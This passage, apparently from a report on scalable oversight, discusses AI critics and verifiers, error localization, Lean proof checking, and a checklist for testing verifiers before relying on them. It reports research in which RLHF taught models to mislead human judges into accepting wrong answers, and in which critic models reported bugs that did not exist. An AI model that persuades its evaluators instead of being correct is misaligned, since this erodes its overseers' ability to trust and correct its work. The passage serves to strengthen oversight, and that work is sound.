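A person had already caught those natural errors, so they provide little evidence about errors that people cannot catch. The inserted bugs are a harder test, but whoever inserted them understood them and could explain them to the people grading the critiques.

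CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. When contractors started from the critic's draft, they often deleted some of its comments but seldom added their own. The resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and contained fewer invented ones. People mainly helped by removing false complaints. The team relied largely on the model to find bugs, and the person was unlikely to point out one that it had missed.

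Training can also make work harder for people to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. The models became better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People who had three to ten minutes to judge each answer accepted more wrong answers after this training, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. The training therefore raised the human supervisor's $\alpha$ in the acceptance formula.

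*Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe as an obstacle to oversight. In one of its studies, people used online research to check GPT-4's answers, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its claims. Taking guidance from the model that gave the answer is risky because the same blind spot can affect both.

Another risk is that reviewers appear to agree strongly because they all read the same AI-written critique. In a very small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anchoring on the critique would produce this pattern, but one paper can't establish a general effect.

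Other results are more encouraging. In *ExCritique* (2026), people who used a visual tool to inspect AI-written explanations found more faulty ones than people with a simpler tool, even in a short session. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tested whether a weaker model can help a stronger one. On 60 problems from two years of the AIME competition, the weaker model solved 40% and the stronger one 71.7%. With critiques from the weaker model, the stronger one reached 75%, a gain equivalent to two more correct answers. This is a small but hopeful sign for supervision by a less capable overseer.

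### What partial localization saves

A verifier doesn't have to be right every time to save work. Suppose a solution with ten steps contains one error, which is equally likely to be in any of them. A person who reads from the beginning checks 5.5 steps on average before finding it. Suppose they check the verifier's chosen step first and, if it is sound, read the others in order. If the verifier picks the right step with probability $q$, the average number of steps checked is

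$$1 + 5\,(1-q)$$

GPT-5 located 68% of the errors in Pandit and colleagues' test. At that rate, the person checks an average of 2.6 steps, less than half as many as without a verifier. Even at gpt-oss-120b's rate of 51%, the average is about 3.5. A verifier that chose a step at random would not reduce the number of steps the person checks.

This is the best reason to use imperfect verifiers, and stronger models should increase the saving. But the saving depends on the person recognizing the error when they see it, which is easy with a wrong subtraction but harder with a step that relies on an unfamiliar theorem.

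The saving also applies only to finding errors. To confirm that a solution has none, the person must still check all ten steps or trust the verifier when it flags nothing. Verifiers are therefore most useful when a flagged error is enough to act on, as when an editor returns a manuscript to its author. They offer much less protection when someone will rely on any work the verifier doesn't flag.

### Formal proof checkers

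Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check proofs using fixed logical rules, so neither length nor confident wording can influence the result. If they report no error, the proof establishes the formal statement. Otherwise, they report where the proof failed.

In a formal version of the incorrect chain for the pens problem, Lean would reject the line 96 − 15 = 84. It could still accept the next line, because 84 divided by 3 is 28. Lean would therefore locate the error in the sense used for step-level verifiers, without needing training data.

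However, a proof assistant may reject a true step until someone supplies the routine details that mathematicians leave out. The program identifies exactly where the formal argument breaks, but a person or another model may have to work out whether the step is false or only incomplete.

The harder problem is to state the right claim. Suppose the person or model that translates the pens problem writes that the shop sold 12 pens instead of 15. Lean would then accept 96 − 12 = 84 and a final answer of 28, because the proof is valid even though it answers a different question. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original question. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is shorter, but in advanced mathematics the statement can depend on long chains of definitions.

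When a claim can be faithfully stated in formal language, an overseer should prefer a proof assistant such as Lean to a learned verifier. Much important work can't be stated this way. Lean can check an equation in a research paper, but it can't determine whether the experiment supports the paper's conclusion or which of two safety proposals deserves funding. In mixed work, people can send the calculations and proofs to exact checkers and spend their own time on the rest.

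### Tests to require before relying on a verifier

Testing a verifier requires solutions whose errors are already known. For work at the edge of human ability, there are three practical sources: problems with exact answers that are hidden from the verifier, solutions that experts have had far more time to check than a supervisor would, and sound work in which people have deliberately inserted errors, as McAleese and colleagues did. The test should include natural errors wherever possible.

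An overseer should require the following:

1. **False acceptance on work of the intended difficulty.** The test should use wrong solutions from the model under supervision, and the overseer should put the result into the acceptance formula with a realistic share of correct solutions. Small tests are not enough for strict limits. To show with 95% confidence that false acceptance is below 1.1%, a verifier would have to reject about 270 wrong solutions in a row.

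2. **Localization that beats guessing.** The verifier should name the first error much more often than a rule that always picks the most common position. Its developers should report this separately for wrong solutions that reach the right answer.

3. **Changes in style.** Testers should pad, reword, reformat and reorder solutions without changing their correctness. They should count how many wrong steps go from rejected to accepted, because an average change in score can hide these cases.

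4. **Changes in content.** The verdict should change when one step becomes wrong, and also when a new number in the question makes an unchanged step wrong. It should not change for an early error when only the final answer is different.

5. **Real reasons.** If the verifier writes critiques, experts or an exact checker should establish how many of the reported faults exist. The sample needs to include correct solutions, where every reported error is invented.

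6. **Results under pressure.** Testers should repeat the measurements on solutions that the verifier has ranked highest among many, and on solutions from a model trained on its scores.

7. **The performance of people who use it.** One group should work with the verifier and another without it, on material that includes errors the verifier misses. If the assisted group overlooks more of those errors, the verifier is making people less careful. A comparison with simply accepting the verifier's verdict would also reveal whether the people add anything.

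8. **Checks during use.** Experts should fully review a random sample of accepted work, without seeing the verifier's verdict first. The overseer needs a limit, set in advance, on how many errors this sample may contain before the verifier is withdrawn.
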